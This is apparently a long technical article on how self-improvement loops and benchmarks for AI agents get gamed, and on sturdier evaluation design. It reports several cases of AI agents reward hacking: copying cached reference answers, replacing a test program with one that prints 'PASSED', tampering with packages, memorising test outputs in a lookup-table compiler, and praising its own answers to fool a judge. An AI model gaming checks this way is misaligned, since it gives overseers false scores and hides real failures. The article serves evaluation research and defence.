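Wahi's oddest failure came from the code around the judge. In an early prototype, the optimiser was rewriting the code-quality judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. With nothing to grade against, the judge returned prose instead of ratings, so the program that read its output defaulted to a 3 for every quality.

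The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the loop promoted the broken prompt as its best candidate. An invented example shows how this can happen. If the reference ratings for four projects are 2, 3, 3 and 4, a generous judge that gives 4, 4, 5 and 5 has an average error of 1.5. A judge that gives every project a 3 without reading any code has an average error of 0.5.

The evaluator failed open when it couldn't read the judge's verdict, as a marker detector does when its log is empty. The fix is also the same, which is to rerun the judge and count a second unreadable verdict as a failure. An evaluator can also compare each candidate judge with a constant guess and reject any that doesn't clearly beat it. The original judge, with an error of 0.96, would have failed that test too.

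Parsing errors can also lower the score of a good edit. In another of Wahi's runs, an agent returned correct findings as a list, but the scoring program expected a different structure and crashed. If a crash counts as zero, the loop discards a good edit. Checking the output format before scoring catches both problems.

### Six attempts to repair a judge

Because the judge was lenient, Wahi tried giving it better instructions over six rounds on 54 code repositories. The repository counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

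| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Repositories | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 44.4% | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in servers | 46.3% | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for leaks in interfaces | 42.6% | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before score | 51.9% | 28 | 0.57 |

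Four rounds of rewording did not improve exact agreement. In the sixth round, Wahi kept the same rubric and changed only the output format, requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score. Exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%.

Wahi's explanation is that a language model writes one token at a time, so if the score comes first, the model then writes reasons to fit it. This would also explain why the verification steps in round 4 did not increase agreement, since the score still came first in the output.

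The improvement is only five repositories compared with round 5, and three compared with the original rubric. With 54 repositories, each percentage has a standard error of almost 7 points, although testing every round on the same repositories makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than that error implies. The fall in average error also suggests an improvement. Putting the rationale first adds almost no overhead and is worth doing, but this experiment is weak evidence for how much it helps.

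The reference scores are also a problem because senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 repositories. Wahi tuned a model to match their ratings, and that model scored the other 39, so most of the table measures agreement between two models. One judge prompt agreed with the reference scores on 80% of a 15-repository tuning set but on only 51.9% of all 54. If the tuning set was the 15 repositories that the engineers rated, the prompt matched the engineers on 12 of 15 and the tuned model on only 16 of 39 (41%).

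Asking a judge to give reasons doesn't reliably protect it from gaming. When Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B reason step by step and took a majority of five verdicts, its acceptance rate for empty answers fell from 66.8% to 50.9%. The same method raised the rate for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question and showing the judge only the response and the reference answer helped more consistently. This suits mathematics, where the judge only has to compare two results, but many open-ended answers make no sense without the question.

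### More optimisation, worse answers

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of what happens when a model trains against a learned judge. The judges were reward models, which are networks that learn to predict which answers people prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, and optimised a language model against other reward models that only approximated it. The gold score rose with the approximate score at first, then fell as optimisation continued.

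For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d* = e^(α/β − 1). The score is back at its starting level when log d = α/β, which is e times as far out, or about 2.7 d*. Beyond this point, the optimised model is worse than the one the developer began with, even if the approximate score is still climbing.

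Nobody has fitted this curve to agents that rewrite their harnesses, and a developer can't use the formula to decide how many turns to run. But it is a good reason not to assume the last version is the best.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same shape for methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted well, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime in which a rising proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward, which is worse than trivial satisfaction.

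Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the experiment with modern judges. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. Judges that did not reason before scoring led to severe hacking at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges delayed the hacking and allowed a higher peak in the gold score. A penalty for moving too far from the original model did not prevent the hacking.

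Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring kept getting higher scores from the gold judge, but at least one did so by gaming it. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that a model based on the small Llama-3.1-8B was declining the tasks and adding claims that its own response was good. This worked on the gold judge even after they rewrote the judge's instructions to forbid it. It also worked on GPT-4.1 in a public benchmark, where the small model beat the baseline in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. A second, stronger judge is therefore a useful check but not a sufficient one, and somebody also has to read a sample of the winning outputs.

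Mahmoud and colleagues measured how the errors build up. They trained a model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria the judge newly marked as satisfied and counted how many a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 unanimously rejected.

With the weak judge, the share of new credit that was undeserved rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it did not grow and stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. For example, they accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion and credited claims that the answers never stated. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but each training setup ran only once, and the panel consists of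 language models that may miss some of the same errors as the judges.

### A rubric can reward false claims

Even a judge that applies its rubric correctly can lead an agent to hallucinate more. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the model they had started from. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher on completeness and 0.85 points lower on factual correctness.

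The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid or to whether its statements were true. Listing the facts a good answer mentions is much easier than listing every way an answer can be wrong. As training went on, the answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues call the link to the rubrics' weighting a correlation, since they did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics to test the explanation.

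If the honesty items in a general quality rubric carry a tenth of the weight, an edit that makes the agent assert more will often raise its total score. It is safer to check factual support separately and require each version to reach a minimum on it, regardless of its other scores.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes making a rubric harder to exploit by randomly omitting some of its criteria at each training step. Dropping 30–50% worked best. It modestly improved scores from a stronger judge, by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another, and narrowed the gap between that judge's scores and the training judge's. A self-modification loop using this method would have to rescore the parent on the child's criteria before choosing between them, because scores based on different criteria aren't comparable.

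### Detectors that read a model's internal state

Another kind of learned detector, called a probe, works from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes internally as it reads or writes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a claim is false. Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes as a reward to reduce hallucination in Google's open model Gemma-3-12B.

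The system uses one probe to find the factual claims in an answer and another to estimate which of them are hallucinated. When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to keep it, retract it or correct it. Two further probes grade the retraction or correction, and these grades are the main part of the reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search supplied the labels for training the probes, which were about 90 times cheaper to run than Gemini.

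The headline 58% reduction in hallucinations is for the whole system, not the trained model alone. Ten percentage points come from the model hallucinating less by itself. Another 35 come from inserting corrections into the answer as the model writes it, which seems to make the rest of the answer more careful. The last 13 come from the corrections fixing individual claims. The system also generated 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and used the probes to help select one. With the untrained model, the same monitoring and inserted corrections already reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%.

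A model trained against a probe might learn to fool the probe instead of becoming more truthful. To guard against this, Prasad and colleagues had the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text, so the trained model couldn't earn reward by changing its own activations. Gemini then graded the final answers using web search, separately from the probes. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't just become more cautious. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, which suggests that training didn't reduce general quality.

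These checks make it likely that the reduction is real, but they are not fully independent of the detector, because the same Gemini setup labelled the probes' training data and graded the results. If Gemini regularly marks a certain kind of false claim as correct, the probes will have learned to do the same, and the final grading won't reveal the error. Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand, which reduces this concern. A grader from another company, or a larger set of human labels, would reduce it further.

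*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) uses a related method for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Its detector uses the strength of signals in a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. The detector is also frozen during training so that the reward keeps the same meaning while the agents change.

Freezing a detector doesn't guarantee honesty, however. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that training with a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. In one worked example, the detector catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. A lie then earns −0.4 on average and a truthful answer earns 1, so honesty is the better strategy. This calculation holds only while the detector catches 80% of lies, and a model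 under training may find the kinds of lie that the detector misses.

Probes would need some adapting for a self-modification loop, because many agents run on proprietary models whose activations the developer can't see. The developer could instead attach the probe to a frozen open model that reads the agent's output. The agent would have no access to the probe or the activations, but it would still write the text that produces them. It could therefore influence the probe's score in the same way as an LLM judge's, although it may find it harder to guess which text would score well.

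### Judges as advisers

Still, a developer who wants to score open-ended text has little choice but to use a judge, because a program can check whether a test ran but can't reliably tell whether a report misleads readers about the result. Judges are also accurate on honest material. On a benchmark of answers with known references, where simple rules might seem enough, Zhao and colleagues found that the best judges were right about 95% of the time, compared with 67% for a rule-based checker.

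Wahi proposes keeping the judge but not letting it approve changes on its own. One model diagnoses failures, a second drafts a change to the agent's prompt, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the draft. None of these models can apply the change. A coordinator applies it if the draft passes both a set of mechanical checks and the Teacher's review.

Let S be the current prompt and p the proposed change. C(p) is 1 if p passes every mechanical check, T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves, and R is the measured pass rate on the training cases. The coordinator applies p only if

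C(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1,

and keeps it after a new evaluation only if

R(S with p) ≥ R(S).

A change that fails a mechanical check is rejected, however highly the Teacher rates it. The checks limit the number of edits and added examples, look for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the new prompt still has a valid format and asks for the same kind of output. They use almost no compute. In one run with 100 cases, the three models together used about 15,000 tokens, while the evaluation used about 45 million.

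Over roughly 50 iterations, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals. Six were changes that passed the mechanical checks and got the Teacher's approval but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence that a judge can't predict how an edit will behave by reading it. The count needs a small correction because it includes the deleted rubric, and Wahi writes that the automatic gate promoted that broken prompt and a person caught it.

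A more serious gap in the rule is that R itself depends on a judge in several suites, so demoting the judge that reviews edits doesn't fix the problem. The preamble full of favoured terms was short and valid and raised the measured score, so the rule would have kept it if the Teacher had approved it. R is also only as reliable as its reference answers. Wahi reports agents that read cached answers and an optimiser misled by a wrong label.

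Other weaknesses are easier to manage. The mechanical checks catch only what someone has listed in advance, so an instruction to read files can get through if it is worded differently. The second condition accepts ties, so edits with no measured benefit can accumulate. After a rejection, the model that drafted the change can revise it up to three times using the Teacher's objections, so it may learn what this particular Teacher accepts. Wahi acknowledges this last problem and limits the retries partly for that reason.

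A designer can narrow the main gap by reporting the parts of a score that come from an LLM judge separately from the rest. In the compliance suites, people had labeled the correct classifications and marked the passages to extract, so neither task needed a judge. If an edit raises only the score for explanations, which a judge grades, the loop should hold the edit back until a person has read some of them.

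## Ground-truth checks and how they fail

The result of a ground-truth check doesn't depend on what the agent says about its own work. A designer can test this by rewriting the agent's final report in more confident language, leaving everything else unchanged, and scoring the run again. An LLM judge may give a different score, but the number of passing tests will stay the same. When the evaluator checks the report itself for hallucination, the agent still chooses which claims to make, but the evaluator compares them with a source the agent didn't write.

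### What can serve as ground truth

| Check | Hallucination it can expose | Safety failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Executed tests | "All tests pass", when some fail | The new login page accepts a wrong password |
| Recorded tool calls | "I searched the database", when no search ran | The agent ran a forbidden command |
| Reference answers | A date that differs from the known one | The agent missed a clause that reviewers had marked as illegal |
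| Verified system state | "I left the settings alone", when the file has changed | Files outside the project folder are missing |

Recorded calls belong in this table only if the evaluator keeps the record outside the agent's reach.

Many safety properties have no ground-truth check. No test settles whether a warning was clear enough, whether advice was dangerous for the person who asked, or whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake. A test also can't show how an agent would behave if it believed nobody was watching. Nor can a program rank harms by severity, which Wahi lists as an open problem. In one case from Wahi, a contract clause contained both an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal and a stray semicolon. The agent flagged the term, but the LLM judge failed the agent for ignoring the semicolon. A program can detect that the term exceeds a limit, but not that it matters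 more than the semicolon.

Rare failures are hard to detect even when every run has a clear verdict. An agent that does something dangerous in 1% of tasks will get through 60 tasks without an incident more than half the time (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). A loop that tests each version on 60 tasks would often give this agent the same perfect score as a much safer one.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) sets a useful standard for tasks graded by tests. A task is valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. Tasks can miss this standard because the agent can access the answers or the grading, the tests cover too little, or the reference answer is wrong.

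### Agents that can reach the answers

In Wahi's early runs, agents had file tools and worked in directories that still held results from previous evaluations. They opened the old results, found the expected answer for the current case and copied it. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We will output this exact string." On a suite of 47 contract-analysis cases, these runs scored 47 out of 47. In an isolated sandbox without the old files, the same agent scored 32 out of 47 (68.1%). Across six suites, the runs with access to old results all scored 100%, while the sandboxed runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

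Copying may not explain the whole difference, because the clean sandbox also removed the agents' tools. Some agents got stuck trying to call the missing tools until Wahi put a firmer instruction near the top of their prompt. But no agent could have earned the perfect score honestly, because the reference answer for one of the 47 cases mistakenly required it to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no sensible reading of the contract supports.

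Answers can also leak through a repository's history. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that the coding tasks in Hyperagents left hidden tests and reference solutions there, and Hyperagents' developers confirmed this.

SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark of 731 tasks based on real changes to open-source projects. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub, which hosts the original projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. It could apparently do about two thirds of the copied tasks without help, so copying means that the score no longer measures an agent's skill, but doesn't prove that the agent lacks it.

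Some agents can't read the answers but can still influence the grading. SWE-bench runs its tests on the repository that the agent leaves behind, and *Truthgate* (2026) points out that a cheating agent controls that repository. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro also ran its grading program in the sandbox where the agent had just worked. Dan and colleagues demonstrated the danger with a scripted agent that got full marks without changing any source code, by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". When some real agents couldn't download a fix, they altered the stored software packages that the tests relied on, or supplied a fabricated version of one. Neither change showed up in the code they submitted.

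The revised benchmark closes both routes. While the agent works, its sandbox can connect only to the language model. Afterwards, the evaluator saves the agent's code changes, applies them to a fresh copy of the task and runs the tests there, so any programs or packages the agent altered don't carry over.

### Tests that cover too little

Bad code can pass a test suite that nobody has tampered with. One SWE-Bench Pro task asked for a cache, which stores results so that a program can reuse them. The tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would pass.

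SWE-bench, which the Darwin Gödel Machine used to select its agents, has the same weakness. Its tests come from each project's developers, and *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes passing them as necessary but not sufficient for a correct solution. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 solutions from one agent, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed, and a study of three other systems, in which an average of 7.8% of passing solutions were wrong.

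If 7.8% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's passes were wrong at every stage of its run, its true score would have risen from about 18% to 46%, instead of from 20% to 50%. Most of the gain would remain, but errors of this size can easily change the order of two versions with similar scores. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench and corrected the program that reads the results. In SWE-bench Verified, a subset of tasks screened by people, these changes exposed 169 wrong solutions that had counted as passes and altered 11 of 45 leaderboard positions. The top two agents had scored 55% and 54.2%, but tied at 53.6% after the correction.

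The problem can be much worse in large programs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of reference code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). For each task, the agent gets a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which covers one feature. A hidden suite, with 93 tests on average, combines the features as a real user would. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

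Δ = s_visible − s_hidden.

For a database, the visible tests check separately that a program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test may ask for all three in one query. One agent wrote separate code for each operation, with no shared record of which columns existed. It passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap (Δ) of 65 points.

Agents came close to full marks on the visible tests almost everywhere, so these scores barely distinguished between them, while their hidden scores varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference code. The relationship is loose (R² = 0.21) because some short tasks involve difficult interactions and some long ones divide easily into parts.

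In the clearest example of cheating, an agent asked to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table and returned the saved output whenever it recognised a program. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests, and a self-modification loop that selected on those tests would do the same.

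An appendix describes an earlier study by the same team, in which agents rewrote code over 100 steps of search guided by a visible score. On 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agents tried to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that do much of the arithmetic in training a neural network. The visible score measured the kernel's speed in isolation, and the hidden score measured how fast a whole model trained when using it. On ten tasks from ALE-Bench, which has problems such as scheduling and packing, the visible score used a limited set of the test cases. An optimisation counted as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the hidden one. By this definition, 73.8% of KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of ALE-Bench optimisations were reward hacking.

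The problem grew with more search. On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks where the visible score improved and the share with a real improvement widened from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. The team also had agents review their own history for signs of hacking whenever the visible score improved. This lowered the hacking rate on KernelBench from 78.5% to 59.1% but raised it on ALE-Bench from 44.1% to 64.8%.

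### Cheating or inability?

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as a sign that the agent gamed the tests. But an agent that honestly tries to build a database and can't get its features to work together will also have a positive gap. This kind of failure would explain why models that scored higher on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. They describe the database with separate code for each operation as an accidental failure.

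Zhao and colleagues also tried adding visible tests that combined features. This should have closed the gap if agents could do such work but lacked a reason to. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. They suggest that some combinations are "genuinely difficult" to implement. A low gap (Δ) doesn't prove quality, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

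The KernelBench result may also count some real improvements as reward hacking. If a kernel takes up 5% of training time and an agent makes it run 1.2 times as fast, training takes 0.95 + 0.05/1.2 ≈ 0.992 of the original time. Measurement noise could easily hide an improvement of less than 1%, and the study would count the faster kernel as reward hacking if the whole training run measured no faster.

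An experiment can separate cheating from inability by making the task impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, if a function should return 4, the altered test passes only if it returns 5. Agents were told that the instructions took priority, so any pass counted as cheating, and an agent that failed at the work couldn't raise the cheating rate. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of SWE-bench tasks that had contradictory tests added.

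More capable models generally cheated more in this experiment, although two newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The models all date from 2025, and the trend partly reflects skill, because an agent must be competent enough to cheat successfully. Still, SpecBench shows the opposite trend, which suggests Δ mostly measures something other than willingness to cheat. *BAITBENCH* (2026) makes a gap easier to interpret by planting a known shortcut in the public data and leaving it out of the held-out data.

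A large gap makes the visible score a misleading basis for choosing which version the loop keeps, whatever caused the gap. The cause does affect which remedy will work. Removing an agent's access to the tests may stop it from memorising them, but it won't help an agent that can't write a database.

A compiler written by Claude Opus 4.6 under human supervision shows that a gap can also arise when the development tests omit something. Its developers tested it with a suite of over 900 C programs and never used SpecBench. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that accepts two. The development suite checked only that valid programs gave the right output.

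This kind of omission matters especially for safety, because test suites mostly check that software does what it should, while many safety requirements concern what an agent should refuse or leave alone. An evaluator needs to add tests for those requirements, ideally within ordinary tasks, since an agent may protect a file when that is the whole task but overwrite it halfway through a longer one.

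### When the reference answer is wrong

A wrong reference answer can make an optimisation loop remove correct behaviour. In Wahi's compliance work, a program turned reviewers' feedback into labels by looking for a particular phrase. If the phrase was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer had written that it broke the rules. The program therefore gave a compliant label to an agreement that lacked required tax clauses. When the agent correctly reported the omission, the evaluator scored the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax-compliance rules from the agent's prompt, which improved the score but made the agent worse at its job.

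The risk depends on how many cases test each rule. Suppose a rule decides the agent's answer on k cases with correct labels and m cases with inverted ones. The agent is marked right on k of these cases with the rule and on m without it, so deleting the rule raises the score whenever m > k. One bad label does little harm if ten other cases test the same rule, but most of Wahi's suites have fewer than 20 cases, so only one case may test a given rule.

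A correct label can also penalise a correct answer if the comparison is too crude. Wahi's evaluator compared the set of words the agent quoted, A, with the set a reviewer had marked, B, and accepted the quotation if

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| ≥ 0.5.

If the reviewer marked 40 words and the agent quoted only the 18 that mattered, the agent scores 18/40 = 0.45 and fails. If it quotes all 40 along with 40 irrelevant words, it scores 40/80 = 0.5 and passes. Wahi reports that the rule rejected good quotations that left out standard wording. A loop optimising against it would tend to favour longer quotations over more precise ones.

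Faulty tasks are common even in prominent benchmarks. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks. For 223 tasks, the only specific change was to files used in grading, such as scripts that ran far more tests than necessary, so the 480 should not be read as a count of wrong grades. But in 141 tasks, the tests required something the instructions never mentioned. In one of these, agents followed the instructions and reported an application's name as "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample".

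In another 15 tasks, the instructions contradicted the tests. These tasks are an accidental version of ImpossibleBench in which cheating earns points. An agent fails them if it follows the instructions, but can pass by recognising the test and returning the output it checks for. This matters more as agents improve, because faulty tasks make up a growing share of the ones they still fail. A self-improvement loop whose score is already near the maximum may therefore have few ways to raise it other than fitting the faults.

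Finding these faults takes a lot of work. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the tasks that Dan and colleagues' automated audits had flagged. Whenever they revised a task's instructions, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution had to solve the revised version. *SpecGuard* (2026) aims to automate part of this work by proving, before any agent attempts a task, that its description and tests conflict.

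### Repairs for failures that never happened

A loop can also act on a false diagnosis when all its labels are correct, because the language model that proposes repairs may report a failure that didn't occur. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with a simple board game in which the researchers knew every move was legal. Five language models read the game records and chose from a menu of guards, which are pieces of code that block or repair bad moves. One guard blocked violations of an unnamed "special rule", though none had occurred.

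When the records contained nothing unusual, the models never chose that guard in 60 runs. When some games happened to include a repeated square, which breaks no rule in this game but resembles a rule in others, they chose it in 15 of 60 runs and cited violations that didn't exist. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15. Either removing the statement that the games contained failures from the text the models received or adding a statement that the list of rules was complete reduced the number to zero.

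Wang and colleagues then ran a four-round loop that accepted any guard that didn't lower the score and never removed one. The score, the share of games without a failure, was already 100%, so the useless guard couldn't change it. The guard was present in 1 of 60 runs after one round and in 11 after four. Most of these cases came from GLM-5.1 and a DeepSeek model that had never invented a failure in the single-proposal tests. Wahi's acceptance rule also allows ties, so it could let in the same kind of repair.

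Requiring each accepted set of changes to raise the score only partly solved the problem. In a separate test with some real failures, the useless guard got into 2 of 60 runs because the model had proposed it alongside repairs that worked. The most effective rule credited a guard only if the model cited a specific failure that an exact check confirmed and the guard prevented. This rule kept the useless guard out of all 60 runs and still let in the real repairs every time.

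As Wang and colleagues point out, this isn't reward hacking, because the score could not go any higher. The guard did no harm in their game, but in a real harness an unnecessary guard adds code and delay and may block legitimate actions. A single artificial game can't show how often real loops invent failures. The remedy is easy to adopt wherever a ground-truth check exists, because the loop can run that check on both the failure a model wants to repair and the repaired agent.

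### What isolation fixes

Isolation works against exploits that depend on access, such as reading saved answers, finding solutions in a repository's history, downloading from GitHub or replacing a Python program. A loop can still give the agent feedback while keeping the final grade separate. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) uses one scorer that the agent can read and a second evaluator, in an isolated container, that recomputes the result on data the agent can't reach. Partial isolation leaves some exploits possible. Zhong and colleagues found that making tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

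Isolating the evaluator does not fix the cache that stores nothing, the compiler that accepts invalid programs or the inverted tax label, because a protected evaluator still applies incomplete tests and wrong labels. Fixing them requires broader tests, several test cases for each important rule, and a person to check any label that a competent agent keeps getting "wrong".

It makes sense to isolate the evaluator before repairing the tests, because a leaked solution can hide faults in them. An agent that copies the official solution will pass even tests for requirements that the instructions never mention, so a faulty task looks sound. Once the agent has to work from the instructions alone, it starts to fail those tasks, and the designer can use the failures to find the faulty tests.

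## Scores that silence or refusal can satisfy

Even an isolated evaluator with correct tests can give full marks to an agent that does nothing, if its score counts only bad events. An agent that answers no questions makes no false claims, one that calls no tools fakes no tool calls, and one that refuses every request never helps with a harmful one. A self-modification loop can produce any of these agents with a one-line edit to the instructions, without tampering with a log or misleading a judge.

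The score has to favour answering when the agent would probably be right and abstaining otherwise. Penalising all silence would be a mistake, because an agent that doesn't know something should say so.

### One hundred questions, three agents

Suppose three agents face the same 100 questions. Agent A answers all of them and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Agent B answers 50 and gets 45 right and 5 wrong. Agent C answers none.

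| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per question | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| Wrong answers per answer given | 30% | 10% | undefined |
| Accuracy (right answers per question) | 70% | 45% | 0% |
| 1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −3 for wrong | −20 | 30 | 0 |

The first measure ranks the silent agent highest. The second is barely better, because C could get a perfect score by answering one easy question correctly and leaving the rest blank. Accuracy has the opposite fault. It favours A, and because it penalises a wrong answer no more than a blank, an agent does best by always guessing.

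The last row follows a rule from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The evaluator sets a confidence threshold t, states it in the question, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The preprint prints 2 for this case, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

If an agent has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

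p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Abstaining scores 0, so answering has the higher expected score when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. An agent that knows its chance of being correct therefore does best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

The choice of t determines which agent wins. With a penalty of L points, A scores 70 − 30L and B scores 45 − 5L. A leads when L is below 1, B leads between 1 and 9, and C leads above 9. A threshold of 0.95 makes the penalty 19, so the silent agent wins again. That may be the right result if a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. The designer should set t from the harm of a wrong answer before the loop starts, and check what the silent agent scores at that setting.

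### How real models compare with silence

Pairs of real models can differ in a similar way to A and B. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave descriptions that matched the facts 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of questions and Gemma on 58.7%. By subtraction, Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on under 3%. Llama's users benefit from reading fewer false statements, but Llama did not show more knowledge than Gemma. If a loop scored only hallucinations, any edit that made Gemma decline more often would produce the same gain, whichever questions it declined.

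*AA-Omniscience* (2025) scores models on correct answers minus incorrect ones, so each incorrect answer carries a penalty of 1. A model that always abstained would score 0 and rank fourth of the 36 models tested.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. With the harsher penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero even though the prompt included the scoring rule, so an agent that never answered would have outscored them. A silent agent's high rank therefore doesn't always mean that the metric is faulty, since the other agents may be overconfident.

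The same experiment included a change that a self-modification loop might discover. The model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Without a stated scoring rule, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised its score with a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.28. A loop that selected on accuracy would have rejected this change.

### The silent version is easier to find

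A search may not find the right behaviour even when the scoring rule rewards it. If a loop starts from agent A at −20 points, adding an instruction to decline everything raises the score to 0 in one step. To reach B's 30 points, the agent has to predict which of its answers are likely to be right.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, showed something similar in model training. They used the penalty rule as the reward for Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a mixture of easy and hard questions where answering everything lost points on average. On 500 separate questions that the model was good at, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering, so that signal had caused its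 silence on the easy ones.

The proposed explanation is that the gradients from both the reward and the usual penalty for drifting from the original model are multiplied by P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model answers. This factor approaches zero as P does, leaving little to push the model back towards answering. A 7B model did recover, but only after about 6,000 steps of near-silence.

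Other training experiments give mixed evidence on how common this is. *KARL* (2026) reports an irreversible collapse into abstention with fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. Che and colleagues suggest that the successful experiments used training data on which answering everything didn't lose points. Their own tests used one model family and short factual questions, which they mixed to meet the conditions for collapse.

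The mechanism is specific to gradient training and doesn't carry over directly to harness edits, but the misleading progress curve does. As the model stopped answering, its average reward rose towards zero, which looks like improvement on a chart. A loop should therefore log the share of questions answered alongside the score.

Che and colleagues repaired the problem by making the model answer every question and report a confidence c. The developer applies the threshold only when deploying the model. The reward for each answer is

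αY + 1 − (Y − c)²,

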